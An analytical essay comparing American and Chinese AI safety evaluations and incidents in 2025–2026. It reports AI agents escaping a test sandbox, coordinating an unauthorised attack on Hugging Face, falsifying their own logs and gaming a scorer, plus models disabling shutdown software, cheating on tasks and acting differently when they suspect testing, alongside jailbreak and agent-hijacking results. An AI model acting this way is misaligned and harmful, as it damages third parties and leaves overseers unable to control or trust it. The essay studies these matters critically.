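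Among the American models, gpt-oss is the most revealing one to compare with DeepSeek's, because both companies released their models' weights. In capability scores that CAISI published in December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, including a software engineering test by 54.8 to 42.6 percent, and lost only on the two cyber tests. Lutnick's boast that "American AI dominates" was true of the best closed models, but much less so of gpt-oss, the only American model on the list that a company could download.

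NIST's announcement doesn't give a separate security score for gpt-oss. If the 8 percent is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused every one. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a narrower range, with American models complying in 5 to 12 percent of cases and DeepSeek's in 95 to 100 percent.

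If that range includes gpt-oss, OpenAI trained much stronger refusals into its open model than DeepSeek did, which is good evidence for the charge that DeepSeek was careless. If it doesn't, filters on the American companies' servers may explain much of the gap.

### Censorship by language, and a cheaper DeepSeek

In its next evaluation, CAISI found that political influence on the answers of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking varied with the language of the question. CAISI asked sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of the Party's talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26 percent in Chinese, much the same as for DeepSeek R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English. Censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so it warned against comparing these scores directly with the earlier ones.

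Moonshot may have trained the model to satisfy Chinese regulators, who care most about Chinese readers. Or the bias may come from Chinese-language training data that censors had already shaped. An American company whose customers write in English is less exposed to it than Chinese speakers abroad are. Kimi K2 Thinking had also reached few people. A month after its release, it had less than 5 percent as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had at the same point.

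In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, this time for capability and cost only. To combine scores from many benchmarks, it used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*pᵢⱼ* = *σ*(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI expresses ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

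CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures showed it matching models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

The gap varied greatly between tests. On graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Private tests are a good check on developers because a model can't have been trained on the questions, but DeepSeek can't rerun them to look for mistakes.

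V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI thought most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 result on cost. CAISI deserves some credit for publishing a result favorable to DeepSeek. But the evaluation included no hijacking or safeguard tests, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the faults found the year before.

### GLM-5.2 breaks the pattern

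Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it about three weeks later. CAISI (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", a very different verdict from the one on DeepSeek.

The biggest change was in the hijacking test, where none of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI ran each model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly available attacks with four malicious goals. For each model, goal and route of attack, the testers first identified the most effective attack, as a determined attacker would.

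CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of attack than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is more tentative because the test covered only one malicious goal and one route.

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when testers applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaking also often made its answers less detailed.

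CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks. In each, a model receives a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The flaw is already known, and the model has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can from it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

The two results are compatible because the exploit tasks had no openly malicious purpose. Security staff also build exploits to learn how serious a flaw is. But safeguards that rely on users to be honest about their purpose offer little protection against criminals.

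GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the test can't show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

CAISI left the model's trained-in refusals in place, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

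### Bare models against protected services

The main dispute about CAISI's method is over its comparison of American models that had both model-level and system-level safeguards with Chinese models that had only model-level ones. For the safeguard and hijacking tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the American models through cloud services, with the same filters and classifiers that the public gets. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters or classifiers.

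CAISI disclosed this choice in an appendix. It said it had matched the conditions in which people would use each model, including people who host the Chinese models themselves. It added that tests of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what someone wants to learn from it.

| Question | Fair comparison | Did CAISI make it for GLM-5.2? |
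|---|---|---|
| Is it safer to host this model or to pay for an American service? | Bare Chinese model against protected American service | Yes |
| What help can a criminal get? | The same, but with the Chinese model's refusals removed | Partly, since it left the refusals in place |
| Is Z.ai's own service safer than OpenAI's? | Two protected services | No |
| Which developer trains better refusals into its models? | Two bare models | No |

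CAISI's numbers are the right ones for a hospital deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, because it would get the bare model. Without its own filters, the hospital would have roughly the protection that CAISI measured.

But the same numbers are a poor guide to how careful a developer was. The biology results compare Z.ai's training alone with Anthropic's training and filters combined, so they don't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully.

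It is reasonable to criticize Z.ai for choosing to release the weights, and so to do without filters, but the same criticism applies to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. Z.ai did show some caution with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls.

In exploit development, the American advantage in safeguards seems to come mostly from the filters and much less from training the models to refuse. For its capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards but left their model-level safeguards on. On the full exploit-development benchmark, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7 percent of the marks and Opus 4.8 earned 38.1 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2. The American models are unlikely to have scored so well if they had refused most of the tasks.

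It is harder to tell how much the same problem affects the 2025 DeepSeek results. TechRepublic reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the companies' interfaces. CAISI could have done that with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but hardly with GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. It probably compared Chinese models on their own with at least some American services. If those services had their filters on, the 94 and 8 percent figures don't measure the same kind of protection.

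### Kimi K3 and the difference between ability and restraint

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to see the most those models could do, so the assessment separates a model's ability to hack from its willingness.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, the same exploit-development benchmark, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20.

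The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two strongest closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

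The network had no active defenders and included a path deliberately left open for the attacker. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

American officials can use these results to argue that Moonshot released a model that helps with hacking when asked, while Chinese officials can use them to argue that American companies have built far more dangerous models and are relying on filters to contain them. A criminal would get more help from Kimi K3 if the filters blocked every attempt, but much more from the American model if he got past them or stole the weights. A full comparison would also need the filters' failure rate, which this assessment didn't measure.

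Readers also cannot check the 76.2 percent average for the top American models because those models were unnamed, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Small differences between scores should be read with caution too, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4 percent in the joint report a few days later.

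By September Z.ai had overtaken Moonshot. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, cited in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The Straits Times reported that the US government put the model about four months behind the leading American systems.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 moderately robust against public jailbreaks, but it used different tests, so the results don't show that Z.ai became more careless. Anthropic also compared an open-weight model with its own protected models, so its result is better evidence of what attackers can obtain than of how well Z.ai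 trains refusals.

Moonshot later took a different approach, saying on 24 October that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This suits an open-weight model better than refusals do, because users can strip out refusals but would have to train the model to give it a missing skill. The reduction is Moonshot's own claim, but anyone could test it once the weights are public.

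### Was the DeepSeek evaluation a hit piece?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the American developer Eric Hartford called CAISI's first evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". By his own account, he makes AI models that don't refuse requests, so he has a stake in persuading people that weak safeguards are acceptable.

He is right on his main factual point. The evaluation didn't report a backdoor, spyware or other malicious code in DeepSeek's weights, and running a model locally doesn't send data to China. He accuses NIST of conflating local use with use of DeepSeek's own app, which does send data there. He has some grounds for this, because NIST's announcement cites downloads of DeepSeek's models as evidence of growing use and warns of national security risks without separating the two cases.

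Hartford's proposed test, however, does not address hijacking. He tells readers to run DeepSeek on their own machine and check that it sends nothing over the network. But a hijacked agent misuses the email and files its user has connected to it, wherever the model runs. He also omits hijacking from his list of what NIST found.

He also complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which he himself calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he has a point, because one American open-weight model is a small sample. Testing Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral would have helped show whether the weakness was specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. He also wanted a comparison with early American models. That would help in judging how fast DeepSeek was learning, but knowing how GPT-3 behaved in 2020 wouldn't help a company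 choose a model in 2025.

Hartford attributes the jailbreaking result to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. If he is right, the result is evidence of a smaller budget rather than hostility, but the model is no safer to use.

His objection to "secret benchmarks" is partly fair. Outsiders can't repeat CAISI's private tests, and a government that accuses a foreign company should make its evidence easy to check. But CAISI publishes some of its benchmarks and describes the private ones in general terms. It also reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own scores on some public tests to check that it had set up their models correctly, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to make the Chinese models look bad.

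He has a stronger point when he says that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. Its political test measures agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, so an American model that uncritically repeated the US government's claims would pass.

### A change of tone

Most of the political wording that angered Hartford came from Lutnick. The tests can't support his claim that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", because CAISI had evaluated only one Chinese developer and hadn't tested any models from France or from Alibaba, another Chinese developer.

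The announcement's summary is closer to the measurements but still forceful, describing DeepSeek's models as "far more susceptible" to hijacking and jailbreaking. CAISI's staff later described the hijacking result more mildly on their research blog, writing that the models "remain more vulnerable than leading U.S. models".

By July 2026 the public summaries were as cautious as the reports. NIST's page on GLM-5.2 doesn't quote a cabinet secretary, and it repeats the report's main findings almost word for word, including the favourable ones, with hedges such as "probably" and "appears potentially more robust". The page on Kimi K3 is similarly dry and gives the limits of the simulated network alongside the results.

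The caution makes these findings more credible but also easy to quote selectively. A politician could cite only that GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks, and a Z.ai salesman only that none of 31 public attacks hijacked it.

### What the government publishes about American models

CAISI has also found serious weaknesses in American models. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 frontier models. They made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. Failure rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always more secure.

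So even if DeepSeek's agents were 12 times easier to hijack, a company would be unwise to trust an American agent with its passwords. The contest also produced evidence that some models really are more secure than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true.

CAISI's post on the contest doesn't name the 13 models or report how each one did, which is typical of how it presents American weaknesses. Its reports on Chinese models name the model in the title and list its faults. They include American models mainly for comparison, sometimes with their own scores, as in the GLM-5.2 report, and sometimes as an unnamed group, as in the Kimi K3 assessment.

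Companies describe some of the other government tests themselves. OpenAI has written about how UK AISI looked for jailbreaks that would defeat the company's protections against biological misuse. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Testing this way probably makes a model safer than publishing a list of its faults after release does, but it also means that the public learns about an American company's weaknesses largely from the company, after it has had a chance to fix them.

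There are decent reasons for the difference. A company may not let testers see unfinished systems if it expects them to publish everything they find, while CAISI can download an open-weight model without asking anyone. But readers who see detailed faults in Chinese models and only a company's own account of American ones will tend to overestimate the gap between them. CAISI could correct this by publishing results for American models in the same format, after a delay to give developers time to fix the faults.

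CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the weeks before China Daily complained that the voluntary American framework exempts Chinese open-weight models from safety testing, and it tested GLM-5.3 in the weeks after. The US government was therefore testing leading Chinese models and publishing the results while the framework took shape, regardless of what the framework asks of their developers. An exemption would instead remove the chance for testers to work with a Chinese developer and get faults fixed before release.

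### Little evidence about loss of control

None of these evaluations were designed to measure whether a Chinese model would act against its operators without being told to. In the hijacking tests an outsider gives the model bad instructions, and in the refusal tests its own user does. Kimi K3 attacked the simulated network because the testers had asked it to. A model could score perfectly on every safeguard and hijacking test and still break out of a test environment to improve its score, as OpenAI's agents did.

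The capability results are relevant to how much damage an escaped model could do. An agent that can work through a 32-step attack when someone directs it could presumably do so undirected. By that measure, losing control of the leading American models would be more dangerous, since they got much further through the network than Kimi K3 did. But the results aren't evidence that any model, American or Chinese, tends to escape.

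To measure that tendency, CAISI would have to give models ordinary work with an opportunity to break their limits, and count how often they took it. Kimi K3's reported escape from a UK AISI sandbox is closer to that kind of evidence. But the claim came from Frontier Security, a private American firm, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, and the joint government assessment doesn't mention it.

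## Which developers' systems have escaped control, and who reports it

The best-documented escape of 2026 involved American AI agents, so the Chinese accusation is based on a real event. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was careless, but less that a race for profit caused the escape. The public record doesn't show that American developers lose control more often than Chinese ones, because only some incidents become public, and that share is probably smaller in China.

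### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack flawed software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do.

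Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw in the program didn't offer a way in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. OpenAI let three outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds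 of assignments.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release did most of this. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. ChinaTalk noted that none of the agents alerted a human.

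The agents also didn't need the attack to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed that the test's automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never set up such a check. METR concluded that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions online, but on either account they broke into another company to cheat on a test.

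This was a loss of control in the full sense, because OpenAI didn't notice for days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had turned back to the company's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of their records in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small, but developers rely on those records to find out what an agent did.

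### Was OpenAI reckless?

The strongest evidence of carelessness is that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. Another agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. They closed one route, rebuilt the software store and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a message board and internet access again.

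OpenAI claimed in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails it uses for public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off filters that would have blocked the agents' answers, but a monitor could have raised an alarm without blocking anything.

In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found increasing attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the system. The training then rewarded these attempts, which the company said may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

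It is harder to show that OpenAI took these risks for money. A research model was the main cause, and the tests were meant to help the company decide which safeguards its products needed. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, so they couldn't settle the question. This limit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network and the company's response. Evidence about how managers made decisions therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

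After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed its training runs for frontier models. It also promised more isolated test environments, stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development and much more monitoring of agents' reasoning. It gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work, CNA reported. Delaying training can set a company back in a race, so OpenAI wasn't putting speed above everything else. But it delayed training only after its agents had attacked another company, although staff had seen the warning signs in May.

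The promises that American companies have withdrawn are better evidence for the Chinese claim about competition. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported having the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries stopped together, and neither offered to pause first.

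METR has documented 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Australia also said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

### Do Chinese systems behave differently?

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, has run the most detailed public test of a Chinese model for loss of control. In October 2026 it put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations to see whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people.

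When the DeepSeek model was warned only that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. This suggests that the model usually prioritized finishing its task unless told otherwise. That is easier to correct than a persistent resistance to being shut down, but an operator who gave only a warning could not rely on the model to allow the shutdown.

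In a longer task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. This was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but in both cases an agent violated a restriction to complete its task.

Fangcun also found that the model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. DeepSeek gave the group no money or special access, which makes both the praise and the criticism more credible.

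The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a test, which is a serious caveat to these results. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found the same behaviour in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which suspected a test in 255 of 660 episodes with a hazardous task and 204 of 660 with a harmless one. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could be more dangerous in ordinary use than Fangcun's figures imply.

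Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, told Global Times that the group had not found problems "specific to DeepSeek" and wanted to highlight ones common to large models. That is a convenient claim to make in a Chinese state newspaper, and the article, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, left out the 39 percent figure. Checking his claim requires giving American and Chinese models the same test.

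Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether four American and three Chinese models would stop when asked to shut down. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. In the main test, the model could verify a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator. In another version, it had no way to check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files the agents were reading, where the right response was to carry on.

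These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands:

| Model | Country | Didn't stop when it could check the request | Didn't stop when it couldn't check | Wrongly stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
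| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | US | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models could check the signature on a shutdown request, all three Chinese models did worse than all four American ones. This is the best evidence that Chinese developers have more work to do on shutdown. But without a way to check, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to stop more than three times as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro. And on another set of programming tasks, Kimi K3 did slightly better than Google's Gemini even with the signature check.

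In the main Terminal-Bench test, the most common reason models gave for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious, so failure to stop wasn't always defiance. Most of those answers came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check. Google's Gemini was among the models most likely to obey a real request, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones, so an attacker could easily have interrupted its work.

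GPT-5.6 Sol almost always obeyed requests to stop when it could check them, although agents running that model had been involved in the July incident. A model can therefore obey a clear order to stop and still break out of a test environment when nobody is giving it orders.

Tests of cheating are closer to what went wrong in July. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an American start-up, launched a tracker of how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of cases, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

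Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were models from the American company Nvidia. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 percent of the time. Rates vary so much among American companies that knowing a model is American does little to predict whether it will cheat. OpenAI's low score is for a newer model than the one that attacked Hugging Face, so it isn't evidence of how carefully the company trained the earlier model.

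Chinese researchers have also found that the leading American companies do well. Concordia AI in Beijing tracks models from 15 developers worldwide. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on tests of their safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Only four models from any country scored above 80 on a test of honesty, which Concordia treats as an early warning sign for loss of control. Concordia's headline for its May 2026 report, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

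### Grading the companies instead of the models

OpenAI's failures in May and July were partly human, so developers' habits matter as well as their models' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing, governance and plans for keeping advanced AI under control. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who had argued in *China Daily* for putting safety first.

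| Company | Country | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US / UK | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F |
| xAI | US | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

The best American companies are clearly ahead, but none of them has a good grade on existential safety, the category closest to loss of control. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was "a global problem, not a regional one", because one company from each of the United States, China and Europe failed.

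The evidence for these grades ends on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the Hugging Face incident. One of the institute's recommendations to OpenAI, which now looks prescient, was to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use, rather than after.

The grades also depend partly on how much a company discloses, because reviewers worked largely from public documents and a survey of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and those four companies have the four lowest scores. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would look much like one that doesn't test at all. A low grade therefore isn't evidence that a company's agents escape more often, though it is fair to mark a company down for secrecy.

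A newer rating, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It is useful for comparing safeguards against misuse, but it doesn't help show which developers' systems have escaped control, because it doesn't cover harmful actions that nobody requested, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

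### Why counting known incidents doesn't work

People who compare the two countries by their public incidents are really comparing four things at once. The number of incidents that the public can expect to know about is:

*K* = *U* × *r* × *d* × *s*

- *U* is the amount of use, such as the number of tasks that a country's agents carry out, including in private tests.
- *r* is the incident rate, or the average number of incidents per task.
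- *d* is the chance that somebody detects an incident.
- *s* is the chance that somebody discloses an incident after detecting it.

Only *r* measures how often the systems go wrong for a given amount of use. Suppose, with invented figures, that each country has 10 incidents in a year and detects them all, but that they differ in how many they disclose:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents (*U* × *r*) | 10 | 10 |
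| Chance of detection (*d*) | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of disclosure (*s*) | 50% | 5% |
| Expected known incidents (*K*) | 5 | 0.5 |

The two countries have the same number of incidents, but Country A appears to have ten times as many. If each incident in Country B independently has a 5 percent chance of becoming public, there is about a 60 percent chance that the public hears of none that year. Commentators in Country A might envy Country B's clean record, and those in Country B might take it as proof of better engineering.

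None of the four quantities is known for either country. Public usage figures leave out private tests, where the July attack began, but they do show heavy use of some Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter alone, according to Fangcun.

American and Chinese developers probably also differ in how well they can detect incidents. OpenAI can search the logs on its own servers, but a developer can't monitor downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Leading Chinese models are more often open-weight than American ones, so some of their incidents may become known only if a user or a victim notices.

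Incidents are hard to count. The break-in at Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that misbehaved, and OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission in May.

### Who has to tell whom

Chinese developers must report incidents, but mainly to their government. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised China's binding incident-reporting requirements. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* relays the law professor Zhang Linghan's explanation that Chinese rules for frontier AI depend on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government" rather than requiring regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Such a system could give Beijing a better view of incidents than Washington has, while foreigners and the Chinese public see very little.

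Some official testing follows the same pattern. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and put two in its high-risk class. It has published a lot about its tests, but most of the results don't name the model. In one case, it wrote only that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output had risen by 200 percent under attack. Customers can't tell from such results which model to avoid, although a regulator may know which company to call.

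Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and for only nine by the time of launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis didn't do the same count for American companies, and the Chinese ones may have tested in private. Test results are also different from incident reports, but a company that rarely publishes routine tests seems unlikely to disclose an embarrassing accident.

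American law doesn't guarantee openness either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the act's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or injury, and the public has no right to see the reports.

The Hugging Face intrusion became public partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, but no other company complained at the time, and OpenAI did not describe those events publicly until August.

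Even the outside investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company could remove any non-public information from METR's text, although METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted. METR also said it worried that its work might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had affected some of its editing choices, but it stood by its conclusions.

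Chinese newspapers gave AI companies in both countries another reason to keep incidents quiet when they used OpenAI's disclosures as evidence that American companies can't control their AI. American officials would do the same if they treated Fangcun's findings as proof that Chinese models are uniquely dangerous. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. That would make disclosure depend less on whether a company expects to look good.

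### Perhaps American agents really do escape more

Apart from differences in reporting, American agents may have escaped more often because they are more capable and have had more opportunities. Even a careless developer's agent won't escape if it can't find a way out of its test environment. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the best American models got much further through a simulated company network than the Chinese model did.

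The number of incidents a year depends on how many opportunities agents find and how likely they are to take each one. Suppose American and Chinese agents each take one opportunity in 100, but American agents find 1,000 a year and Chinese agents find 200. American agents would then cause 10 incidents and Chinese agents two. The American record would be worse even if every incident were reported and the agents were equally well behaved.

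The July incident fits this explanation quite well. OpenAI said that the agents responsible for most of it had used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. This takes a lot of computing power, and American companies have more of that than Chinese ones. The agents also shared what they learned, so each could exploit openings that others had found.

Chinese developers may have fewer known escapes partly because their agents are less able to escape. That doesn't excuse OpenAI, because a developer that builds a more capable agent needs stronger containment. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and GLM-5.3 was already only months behind in hacking. When OpenAI's research model misbehaved, the company could restrict access to its weights, but a developer can't do that once people have downloaded a model.

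## Whether blame crowded out cooperation in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI was on the agenda each time, and the two governments set up a dialogue on its risks even as people in both countries kept accusing the other side. Blame didn't stop the governments from talking, but it is harder to tell whether it kept their agreements small.

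The record of 2026 best fits the view that blame and cooperation ran in parallel, with the same governments, and sometimes the same officials, doing both. Some of it is also consistent with the possibility that blame narrowed the talks to a few subjects that embarrassed neither side. It fits less well with the view that blame prevented cooperation, in which case talks should have stalled when the accusations were loudest.

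### May in Beijing

When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, he and Xi discussed AI and agreed to set up a dialogue on it between their governments. The plan became public on 19 May. Tian (2026) reported in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that the two sides framed it differently from the start.

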